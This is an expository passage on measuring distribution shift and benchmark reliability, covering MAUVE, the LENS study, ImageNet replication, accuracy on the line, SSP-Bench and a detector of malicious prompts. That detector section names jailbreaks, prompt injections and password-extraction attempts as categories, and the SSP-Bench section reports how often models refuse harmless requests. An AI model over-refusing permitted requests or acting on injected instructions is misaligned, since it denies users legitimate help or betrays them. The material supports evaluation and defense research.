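The score also depends on a scaling constant. If chats and agent tasks are the only two clusters in the running example, a constant of 1 gives a MAUVE of about 0.98 and a constant of 5 gives about 0.68. For reasons like this, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, advise comparing scores across pairs of distributions and not reading much into a single value. They recommend at least 1,000 texts per sample, because smaller samples make distributions look more similar than they are. They also warn that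 the score may not separate texts shorter than 256 tokens (roughly 190 words), and many real prompts are far shorter.

Clustering discards information too. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) showed that the divergence between two collections of text equals the divergence between their clusters plus the divergence within clusters. MAUVE leaves out the second part, which is never negative, so it understates the difference. If questions about how locks work share a cluster with questions about how to pick them, users could switch from one to the other without changing the score. Pimentel and colleagues also found that shuffling a text's sentences noticeably affected its cluster, while deleting every "a" and "the" had little effect.

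### The Δ-score

The Δ-score measures whether new texts lie further from the centre of a reference collection than the collection's own texts do. Seegmiller and Preum (2023), in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*, first define the depth of a text as

depth = 2 − average distance from the text to the texts in the reference collection,

where distance depends on the angle between embeddings. A typical text has high depth and an outlier has low depth. The Δ-score is the chance that a random new text is at least as deep as a random reference text. If the collections match, it is 0.5, and lower values mean that the new texts are more peripheral. In one test, synthetic sentences scored 0.41 against the human-written ones they imitated. Repeated samples of 500 texts gave estimates with a standard deviation of only 0.009.

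This score falls below 0.5 only when the new cases tend to be less typical than the reference cases. In the running example, agent tasks are outliers relative to the test, and the cases in use score 0.325 (counting ties as half). With use as the reference and the test as the new collection, the score is 0.675. The two distributions are the same in both calculations, but someone watching for values below 0.5 would see a shift only in the first. For the same reason, they would not notice if all users began to ask the most typical kind of question.

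### Perplexity and word overlap

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. To measure shift, an analyst trains a model on the old prompts and computes its perplexity on the new ones. This can detect new kinds of prompts, but not the disappearance of old kinds. It can also miss new kinds if the model had broad pre-training, because the model may predict a prompt well even if the old prompts included nothing like it.

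BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many runs of one to four words in one sample also occur in the other, with a penalty for differences in length. It needs no embedding and takes little compute. "How do I fix my sink?" and "Ways to repair a leaking basin" get a very low score despite their similar meaning, while prompts that share a template can score high even if their topics are entirely different.

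### Distances and losses in the LENS study

For LENS, Seegmiller and Preum used WildChat as a public substitute for private traffic. They started from a version without toxic conversations, selected English ones, removed duplicate prompts and kept each user's first message with the model's reply. This left about 479,000 pairs, which they divided in three ways:

- **Time:** 12 batches of equal size in date order, which they call months. Models trained on earlier batches faced prompts from a later one, in 64 settings.
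- **User group:** eight groups, based on when a user first appeared and how many prompts the user sent per day, with internet addresses standing in for users. Pairing each group with every other gave 56 settings.
- **Place:** nine cities, states or regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo, which gave 72 settings.

These 192 settings drew on 27 training sets. The researchers produced the 81 models by fine-tuning three small open models (Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) on each set. In every setting, a model and an "oracle" both answered 100 prompts from the target group. The oracle was the same base model fine-tuned on data that included the target group. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged which answer was better or declared a tie. The researchers also measured 72 pairs of random samples to see how much distance arises by chance.

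| Split | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | not given | not given | not given |

MAUVE, the Δ-score and BLEU were all lower for every kind of split than for random samples, which means more shift. But perplexity showed slightly less shift between user groups than between random samples. The Δ-score also depended on the embedding model. For the time splits, it averaged 0.496 with Llama, which is almost no shift, and 0.405 with the larger Qwen model.

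Seegmiller and Preum report a "73% average loss", which means that the shifted models lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons, not that their answers became 73% worse. The loss rate would be 100% if the judge preferred the oracle's answer every time, even if only slightly. With 16% ties, two equally good models would each lose about 42% of comparisons, so the 44% loss rate across time is close to parity. Excluding ties, the shifted models lost 54% of comparisons across time, 98% across user groups and 99% across places.

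Across different kinds of split, a larger distance does not reliably mean a higher loss rate. User groups are closer together than time periods by all three measures in the table, but their loss rate is twice as high. Places are much further apart than user groups on MAUVE, but have almost the same loss rate. Models trained on prompts from Tokyo lost 77% of comparisons on prompts from California, even though the MAUVE score for that pair was 0.54, the same as the average for time periods. Within one kind of split, distance tracked losses more closely. Both shift and losses grew as the gap between training and test months widened, and the 77% loss rate for Tokyo and California was below the average for places.

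This is to be expected in general, because all of these instruments compare prompts, while the effect of a shift also depends on how a particular model handles them. In the running example, the change of mix alone more than quadruples the failure rate. A second model that failed equally often on chats and agent tasks would show no rise, although the distance between test and use would be the same. Pure concept shift leaves every distance in the table unchanged. Estimating the expected loss from a distance therefore requires measured losses for that kind of shift and that model.

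### Why did the oracles win almost everything?

Winning 98% or 99% of decided comparisons is surprising against an opponent with the same base model and the same amount of training data. Several features of the study could have produced this result.

The oracles for user groups and places were trained only on data from the target, but the oracle for a given month was trained on a random sample from all months up to and including that one. The oracle for month 7 was trained on months 0 to 7, so only about an eighth of its data came from the target month. About half came from months 0 to 3, so a model trained on those months should perform similarly to the oracle, however much a shift over time actually hurts performance. Some of the difference between 44% and 87% therefore comes from the choice of oracle, which weakens the comparison between time and user groups but does not affect the comparison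 between user groups and places.

Unequal training sets do not explain the gap between shifted models and their oracles. Each model trained on the same number of prompts as its oracle (10,000, or 5,000 for places). Every group also served as both the training source for a shifted model and a target. If one group's data produced better models, those models should have won on other groups' prompts too, but shifted models almost never won.

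A few prolific people may account for much of what looks like a difference between places. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but people who use a chatbot for routine work often send the same template with a few words changed. If some versions went into the oracle's training set and others into the test set, the oracle was trained on near-copies of the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts, chosen to show the sharpest contrast between groups, and found one high-volume template several times. Their examples include two requests from Pennsylvania for scripts about college sports and two from Massachusetts for a "vividly detailed" story.

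For *Show or Tell?*, a study of how people phrase requests, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) had to filter out consecutive WildChat conversations that were too similar or too close together in time. They also found that individual users' phrasing tends to stabilize as they gain experience. In their filtered data, 11% of users sent 28% of the requests.

Templates are probably not the whole explanation, though. Low-volume users wrote more varied prompts, so their oracles should have had a smaller advantage. But loss rates varied little across the user-group settings, with a standard deviation of only four points. Splitting the data by user, so that nobody's prompts appear in both the oracle's training set and the test set, would check this directly.

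GPT-4o was the only judge. It may be biased toward a certain style, and the oracle had more practice at the style of reply that OpenAI's models gave to that group. Its instructions were to ignore the order and length of the answers, but it may not have followed them. However, it found near parity in the time settings, so a general bias toward the oracle's answers is unlikely. Human ratings of a sample, with each pair shown in both orders, would help settle whether the judge was biased.

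The most useful figure missing from the study is the loss rate for random splits. Two models trained on separate random samples of WildChat should be evenly matched, so if the oracle still won nearly every comparison, the procedure would be at fault. In May 2026 the study's code repository, *pkseeg/lens* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026), still held only a placeholder, so outsiders could not easily run this check.

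For now, the distances are better supported than the loss rates because they do not depend on the oracle or the judge. However, one of the supposedly English prompts from Paris is in French, so language may account for part of the distance between places. The loss rates come from small models, each instruction-tuned on a few thousand examples, so they are most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on one group of customers and then offers it to another. LENS gives little basis for predicting how much a large commercial assistant would lose, since such an assistant is trained on far broader data.

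### Harmful-request benchmarks and ordinary users

LENS compares users with other users, while Kaur compared users with safety benchmarks. The user prompts were 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the benchmarks were AdvBench and the 400 prompts of HarmBench, both public sets of harmful requests. Kaur represented each prompt in two ways, by its words and two-word phrases (with more weight on rarer ones) and by a neural embedding.

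Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by words and 0.19 by embedding. Between benchmark prompts and real ones, the averages were 0.057 and 0.055, less than a third as high. The benchmarks also differed from real prompts on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and another distance measure. On those measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as either was from ordinary users' prompts, so agreement between the two benchmarks would not show that they represent real use.

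The similarity figures are hard to interpret without the average similarity between two ordinary prompts, which Kaur does not report. Ordinary prompts cover everything from recipes to computer code, so two random ones may have little in common. If their average similarity is also about 0.055, then a benchmark prompt resembles a typical user's prompt as much as another user's prompt does, and the benchmarks stand out mainly for being narrow. The samples would still differ, because the MMD formula applied to the embedding figures gives at least 0.19 − 2 × 0.055 = 0.08, whatever the missing average is. But the remedy depends on the problem, since a narrow benchmark needs more variety and one that is far from its target needs prompts from a different source.

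Ordinary prompts may also be the wrong comparison for AdvBench and HarmBench, which are supposed to resemble the requests of people who want to cause harm. Such people send a small part of all traffic, so a benchmark could be far from ordinary prompts and close to real attacks. Kaur says the comparison cannot rule this out, because LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use. Removing duplicates also hides how common an attack is, since a prompt that a thousand people copied would count once. LENS cannot settle the question either, because it first excluded toxic conversations. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and considers building one more urgent than adding prompts to the existing benchmarks.

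## What happens to scores and rankings when a benchmark is rebuilt

Researchers can build a second test the same way as the first and run the same models on both, instead of measuring the distance between two sets of inputs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had worked on for almost ten years. In ImageNet, a model has to assign the object in a photograph to one of 1,000 categories. CIFAR-10 has smaller images and ten categories.

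ImageNet's creators had collected candidate photographs from sources such as the photo site Flickr. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the ones that showed the right object. Recht and colleagues repeated this process:

1. They searched Flickr for each category and kept photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals.
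2. They showed workers grids of 48 images and asked them to select every image that belonged to the category. Some original ImageNet images were mixed in.
3. For each image, they calculated the selection frequency, which is the share of workers who selected it. At least ten workers saw each image.
4. They drew ten new images per category so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original images, and removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

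Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On a more lenient measure, which accepts the right category anywhere in a model's top five guesses, the best model lost six points, equivalent to about five years of progress in the field.

Chance cannot explain a fall of this size, because 10,000 images give a margin of error of about one point. The results also count against adaptive overfitting as the cause. Researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the same test images, so the models could have become suited to those images. If that had caused the fall, the newest models should have gained little on the new images, but each extra point on the original ImageNet test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

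The other possible cause was that the new images were harder. To see how much the choice of images mattered, Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same candidates:

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected the image | 85% | −3.2 points |
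| Highest selection frequency in the category | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, but average accuracy varies by 14 points across them. People may not notice this kind of difficulty. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, the new images that were hardest for the models were not significantly harder for humans.

### How noisy ratings let harder images in

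The matched set should have been no harder than the original, because workers had selected its images slightly more often (73% against 71%), yet accuracy still fell. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the fall to noise in these selection frequencies. With only about ten workers per image, a selection frequency is a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select the image. The Flickr candidates included many poor images, so a candidate's selection frequency was often high by chance. For an ImageNet image with the same frequency, chance was a less likely explanation, because the image had already passed an earlier round of selection.

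Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time, about one in 1,024. These coins now have the same record as the ones that always land heads, but on new flips they will land heads only half the time.

A simplified model gives the size of the effect. Let s be an image's true selection frequency. Suppose s follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, among the Flickr candidates, and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which favours higher values, in ImageNet. If n workers rate each image, the true frequencies in the rebuilt set follow

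p_new(s) = n/(n + α + β) × p_ImageNet(s) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × p_Flickr(s).

With ten workers and α = β = 2, the second weight is 4/14, or about 29%. The rebuilt set is as difficult as if 29% of its images had come from the unfiltered pool. For example, an image that seven of ten workers select has an expected true frequency of 67% if it comes from ImageNet but 64% if it comes from Flickr. With 40 workers the unfiltered share falls to 9%, but no finite number of workers removes it.

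Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 workers per image to rate both sets again. The workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7% of the time, so the new set's rate was more than four points lower, rather than two points higher as it had first appeared. Both figures are higher than before, perhaps because the researchers accepted only workers with good records. But the bias also appears in the first study's data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five ratings per image instead of ten, the fall in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

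To estimate how the models would have done on a matched set, the researchers used importance weighting to make the new images match the selection frequencies of the originals. Treating the frequencies from the 40 ratings as exact reduced the estimated average fall from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for the remaining noise reduced it to 4.6, and a statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5 points.

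The remaining 3.6 points could come from adaptive overfitting, from real differences between the images or from further flaws in the matching. For instance, two groups of workers had approved the original images, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while only the later group had approved the new images.

The correction also weakens the case against adaptive overfitting. After it, each additional point on the original test corresponded to 1.01 ± 0.09 additional points on the new one, so newer models no longer had a clear advantage on the new images. Strong overfitting would have made them fall behind, but they did not. However, Recht and colleagues had already pointed out that overfitting might lower every model's score by about the same amount, which comparing old and new models would not detect.

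The same bias can affect any test matched to an older one using noisy ratings. Suppose a developer replaces the prompts in a safety benchmark with new ones that a few raters judged equally harmful. If most of the candidate prompts were mild, the ones with high ratings will tend to be milder than their ratings indicate. The same models may then refuse fewer of the new prompts than of the old ones. Collecting a second set of ratings after choosing the prompts would reveal the problem.

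### Accuracy on the line

The rebuilt ImageNet test lowered the scores but hardly changed the rankings. The models in 21st and 64th place kept their positions. Near the top, the models in first and fourth place had been only 0.4 points apart, and they became third and first with the same rounded score of 72.2%. A straight line summarizes the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

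*Accuracy on the line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reported similar relationships across many datasets and kinds of shift. Its title is now the name for the general pattern, in which models that do better in-distribution also do better out-of-distribution.

The line also gives researchers a way to define robustness. A model can do better on shifted data simply because it is better overall, which moves it up along the line. If it does better than the line predicts, it has effective robustness:

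effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted by the line.

For example, the model that scored 82.9% on the original images scored 72.2% on the new ones. The line predicts 71.8%, so the model's effective robustness is 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error. Recht and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist small adversarial changes. It fell almost exactly on the CIFAR-10 line, so that resistance gave it no extra protection against this shift.

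Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Applying the inverse of Φ to a classifier's accuracy gives (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which is linear in skill s. This is true for any test, so a classifier's transformed accuracy on one test is a linear function of its transformed accuracy on another. The real ImageNet results also fit a line better after this transformation.

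Suppose σ is 1 on both tests and the average difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5. A classifier that scored 80% on the first test will score 69% on the second, and one that scored 60% will score 46%. The weaker classifier loses 14 points and the stronger one 11, although the images became harder by the same amount for both. A slope slightly above 1 in percentage points, like ImageNet's, therefore doesn't show that better models are more robust.

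This model assumes that every classifier finds the same images hard. Shortcuts can break that assumption, because they make some cases hard only for the models that rely on them.

### When better models do worse

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a chest X-ray dataset in which many images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model can score well by detecting the tube, but it will then miss patients who have not been treated yet.

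Suppose 90% of the collapsed lungs in the training images have a tube. Model A relies only on the tube and finds 90% of cases, while model B relies on the lung itself and finds 80%. At a second hospital that also takes most X-rays after treatment, A still finds more cases than B. In an emergency department where only 10% of these patients have a tube, A finds 10% of cases and B still finds 80%. Both settings are new, but only the emergency department reveals A's shortcut.

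In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most popular benchmarks for this purpose are like the second hospital. They worked out the conditions a shift must meet to reveal that a model relies on shortcuts, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the datasets they examined still showed accuracy on the line, so they conclude that these datasets are the wrong tests for methods meant to remove shortcuts. Better tests could use events, such as a pandemic, that change how shortcuts relate to the right answer.

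Text benchmarks have a similar problem. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared results on datasets that researchers use as out-of-distribution tests of question answering with known shortcuts in the models. Some datasets were much better than others at revealing how far a model relied on shortcuts.

A benchmark that cannot reveal shortcuts may still be useful for other purposes. If all of a developer's customers are like the second hospital, a test there correctly shows that they will do better with model A. But good results there are not evidence that A examines the lung.

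#### Wrong labels

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels in the training data can reverse the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five, using digits coloured so that colour partly predicted the label. They made some of the training labels wrong and trained the networks until they fitted every example, including the mislabelled ones. The out-of-distribution test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks that did better in-distribution also did better on this test when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on it when many were.

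To memorize a wrong label, a model has to use features that have nothing to do with the right answer. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when a weighted sum of features is above zero, and the sum for some image is 1. If it gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 200 irrelevant features, their effects may largely cancel out on familiar data. But a shift that moves all 200 features by one unit in the wrong direction lowers the sum from 1 to -1 and changes the answer. More training data does not necessarily help. In an experiment with artificial data and simple classifiers, enlarging a training set that had some wrong labels raised in-distribution accuracy, but it also gave the classifiers more wrong labels to memorize, which lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

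The reversal also occurred with satellite images, where Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 models and gave each training label a 50% chance of being corrupted. But it occurred only when there was a shortcut, some labels were wrong, and the models memorized all the wrong labels. The relationship stayed positive without wrong labels, and was weaker but still positive when the models did not fit all of them, for example because training stopped early. Few developers would knowingly accept so many wrong labels, so the experiment shows that a reversal is possible but provides little evidence of how common it is.

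#### Groups hidden in the average

Even when the overall relationship is positive, it can be negative for a large part of the data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to look for such cases:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same data and measure their in-distribution accuracy.
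2. Record which out-of-distribution examples each model gets right.
3. Search for a group of examples, of a chosen size, on which out-of-distribution accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with in-distribution accuracy.
4. Measure the correlation for that group again, using models that played no part in the search.

A correlation of 1 means the two accuracies rise together in a perfect straight line, and −1 means one falls as the other rises. The table gives the largest group the researchers found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

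| Task and new setting | Out-of-distribution examples | Largest group | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments, different demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour images, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects, new photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour images, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
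| Wild animals, new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects, sketches instead of photos and paintings | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the images but −0.60 in the group of 55,000, which is about three-quarters of them. Both can be true if better models lose a little accuracy on that group and gain much more on the rest. For example, if a model that is one point better in-distribution does 0.2 points worse on 77% of the new X-rays and 4 points better on the other 23%, its accuracy on all of them is still about 0.8 points higher. The correlation within the group measures how consistent the pattern is, but not how much accuracy the better models lose there.

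Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks. In random groups of examples, the correlation stayed strongly positive. It was near zero among the examples that models most often got wrong, so the method does more than pick out hard or mislabelled examples. The result also held when the search and the final check used different families of models, although the correlations were weaker. Choosing the examples whose embeddings were furthest from the training data did not find the negative correlations, so a large distance doesn't identify the cases where better models do worse.

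It is less clear what the selected cases have in common. In the X-ray data, one category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the selected images, compared with 61% of all images. That difference is statistically significant but too small to define the group. For the ordinary photographs, AI-written descriptions did not reliably explain the selection.

The method also chooses examples by looking at the models' answers, so it can show that such a group exists but can't estimate how the models would do on a group chosen in some other way. According to the preprint's abstract, accuracy on the line is "often" an artifact of averaging over different examples. The conference abstract uses "can be" instead, which fits the evidence better.

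### What a ranking can still support

Accuracy on the line remains a good description of average accuracy across a wide range of models. Salaudeen and colleagues reproduced it with hundreds or thousands of models per dataset before they began selecting examples. A developer can reasonably use a benchmark to rule out models that are clearly worse, provided the shift to the new setting resembles those on which researchers have checked the relationship. The benchmark is less useful for choosing between two models within a point of each other, and it does not show how accurate the winner will be in use.

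The critics have shown that a strong overall correlation isn't evidence that models avoid shortcuts, but not how often choosing the higher-scoring model makes things worse in practice. Their objection is still especially important for safety, where most of the harm may fall on a small share of cases that barely affect the average. A hospital choosing between models could decide in advance which groups matter most, such as patients with an untreated collapsed lung, and compare the models on each group separately. This avoids the main weakness of OODSelect, which is that it uses models' answers to define the groups.

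### When the new test is already in the training data

All of these comparisons assume that researchers know what data the models learned from, but they often don't for models trained on large parts of the web.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text, without training them further on these datasets. On the groups where the correlations had been negative for the other models, they were positive for the vision-language models. The lowest was 0.62, and the correlation for the X-rays was 0.94. The researchers advise against concluding from this that broad training removes shortcuts. The vision-language models may never have trained on either the "familiar" or the "new" images, in which case both are out-of-distribution for them. Or they may have trained on both, since many of the datasets are public.

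Effective robustness is hard to interpret when a model may have been trained on some of the test images. Suppose a line fitted to ordinary models predicts 60% on a set of sketches, and a web-trained model scores 75%. Its effective robustness appears to be 15 points. But if half of the sketches were in its training data, it might have scored 95% on those and 55% on the rest, which is five points below the line's prediction.

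A rebuilt test also stays new only for a while. Recht and colleagues published their new ImageNet images in 2019, so models trained on later web data may have seen them. Removing exact copies from the training data may not be enough, since Spiesberger and colleagues found many reworded duplicates of test questions in the training data for Olmo 3. Evaluators who can't access the training data are safest using material created after training ended, though even that can closely resemble old examples.

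### New prompts for language models

Rebuilding a language model test usually means writing new prompts. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new prompts to test safety, privacy, factual accuracy and over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. For over-refusal, they had a language model write harmless questions based on Wikipedia articles, used automatic checks to remove unsuitable ones, and favoured questions on which a panel of models disagreed. They then compared the results with those from aiXamine, a leaderboard that uses fixed prompts.

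Among the 14 models in the main comparison, GPT-4o fell from third place to ninth on over-refusal. Its score rose from 94.4% to 96.1% of harmless requests answered, but other models improved more. The top nine models all scored between 96.1% and 100% on the new prompts, so small differences could change the order. In a larger comparison of 24 models, GPT-4o fell from fourth place to 14th with the same two scores. Someone who saw only the ranks might think GPT-4o had become much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

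The over-refusal rankings were fairly stable overall. The old and new tests put 82% of model pairs in the same order. Their Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders, was 0.649. Rankings from three separate runs of the prompt generator agreed with each other more closely, with an average τ of about 0.85, so the difference between the old and new rankings is probably more than random variation in the new prompts.

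The safety rankings, by contrast, seemed unrelated, with a τ of −0.016. Deniz and colleagues attribute this to the old leaderboard, which averages two kinds of test. Seven tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two use moderation software to check its output for harmful language. When the researchers kept only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670, so much of the apparent instability came from comparing a mixed score with a test of refusal alone.

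The size of this effect depends on which models are compared. For ten models that are also on the HELM Safety leaderboard, the mixed score had a τ of 0.467 with the new test, which is far from zero. Those ten did not include the Qwen 3.5 models, which had very high refusal rates on the new prompts but low moderation scores. Deniz and colleagues' explanation for those low scores is incomplete. They say that refusals give moderation software little text to assess, but a short refusal should contain little harmful language and so score well.

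The paper's safety percentages are unreliable because two of its tables give very different rates from what appears to be the same judge. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has a safety rate of 85.5% in one table and 13.5% in the other. Until the researchers explain the difference, their finding that the largest Gemma 3 model is less safe than the smallest needs confirmation.

Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce ImageNet's original distribution, while SSP-Bench uses new prompts selected to separate models. This selection makes SSP-Bench good at revealing differences that a nearly perfect score on an old test would hide, but it also means that the scores do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, where many prompts are easy for every model.

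### When the task itself changes

A single new test does not show how performance changes as the shift grows. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered 100 school mathematics problems at five levels of severity, producing 4,473 test questions. Six kinds of change leave the right answer the same: paraphrasing, typing errors, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. A seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the right response is to refuse or point out what is wrong.

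Accuracy declined gently up to level 4 and then fell steeply at level 5, where the unanswerable questions rest on an impossible premise. For example, a question might ask how many apples are left after someone eats 12 of their 10 apples.

| Model | Original problems | All level 5 questions | Impossible premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98% | 65% | 7–8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 46% | 7–8% |
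| GPT-4o mini | 89% | 41% | 7–8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72% | 41% | 47% |

The levels for unanswerable questions are different types of problem, such as missing information at level 1 and an invented source at level 2, rather than increasing amounts of the same change. The steep fall therefore does not show a general limit on how much change the models can tolerate. The models recognized missing information in 92% to 95% of cases. An impossible premise changes the task, because the usual approach of calculating an answer is now wrong. The overall score at level 5 also depends on how many of these questions the level contains.

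When the right answer stayed the same, the two strongest models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept at least 80% of their original accuracy even at level 5 on every change except conflicting instructions. GPT-4o mini fell below that threshold with even the mildest irrelevant sentences. The models' ranking on the original problems matched their ranking on some of these changes, but not on impossible premises, where the weakest model did best.

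The test format may have contributed to the failures on impossible premises. Golsefid told the models to return a final number in a machine-readable format, which may have discouraged them from objecting to the question. GPT-4o mini also judged the responses to unanswerable questions, including its own, and Golsefid did not check its judgments against human ratings. Repeating the test with "cannot be answered" as an accepted response would show how much of the failure was due to the format.

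## How the split between training and test data changes the score

Building a new benchmark takes time and money, so developers often divide the data they already have into one part for training and another for testing. The way they divide it determines how closely the test cases resemble the training cases. Three kinds of split are common when the data come from several datasets:

- In five-fold cross-validation, the developer shuffles all the examples together and divides them into five parts. Five rounds of training follow, each leaving out one part for testing.
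- An official test set consists of examples that a dataset's creators set aside for testing. The developer trains on the rest of that dataset, along with the others.
- In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the developer trains on every dataset except one, tests on the missing one, and repeats this for each dataset.

### One detector under three splits

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared all three on a detector of malicious prompts. The detector was a simple probe that used the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The data were about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. The malicious prompts included direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material, such as an email, that an AI system reads while working for someone. The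 harmless prompts included office emails and everyday instructions.

| Split | AUC |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.996 |
| Official test sets | 0.997 |
| Leave one dataset out | 0.912 |

At an AUC of 0.996, the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a malicious one in 0.4% of random pairs. At 0.912, it does so in 8.8% of pairs, 22 times as often. The official test sets did not show this drop because their prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. Fomin repeated the comparison with probes on three other models, and the gap between cross-validation and leaving out a dataset ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four models.

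Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could also compare accuracy on each one with and without training data from the same source:

| Dataset | Accuracy on official test set | Accuracy when left out of training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
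| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Each dataset's two accuracies come from different samples, and deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so its gap could be due to chance. The size of a loss also depends on the underlying model. When Fomin left out InjecAgent, a set of injections in the output of software tools, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of them and the probe on the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, detected none.

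The AUC of 0.912 may be too low because of how it was calculated. Fomin merged two similar datasets, trained 17 classifiers that each lacked one dataset, and pooled their scores. If those scores are on different scales, the pooled AUC can be lower even if each classifier ranks prompts well. This is less of a problem in cross-validation, where the classifiers train on nearly the same mix of data. But pooling can't fully explain the drop from cross-validation, because the AUC within single left-out datasets was as low as 0.655.

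### Recognizing the source instead of the attack

Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. For these 11, any feature that identifies the dataset also determines the correct label. A probe can learn that text formatted like an office email is harmless without learning anything about attacks.

Based on the dataset sizes, someone who knew only which dataset each prompt came from could label about 90% of prompts correctly by always guessing that dataset's more common label. Ranking prompts by the share of malicious prompts in their source dataset would give an AUC of 0.97. The probe's AUC of 0.996 under cross-validation is therefore weak evidence that it recognizes attacks.

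The datasets are also easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a second classifier to predict which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

The average gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, so datasets with a single label are not the only cause. The two kinds of prompt within a dataset may differ in ways specific to that dataset, for instance because its creators collected them from different places.

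#### The retention score

To look for features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. The retention score of feature j is

r_j = min_i w_j^(−i) / w_j,

where w_j is the feature's weight in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is missing. Fomin limits the values to between 0 and 2.

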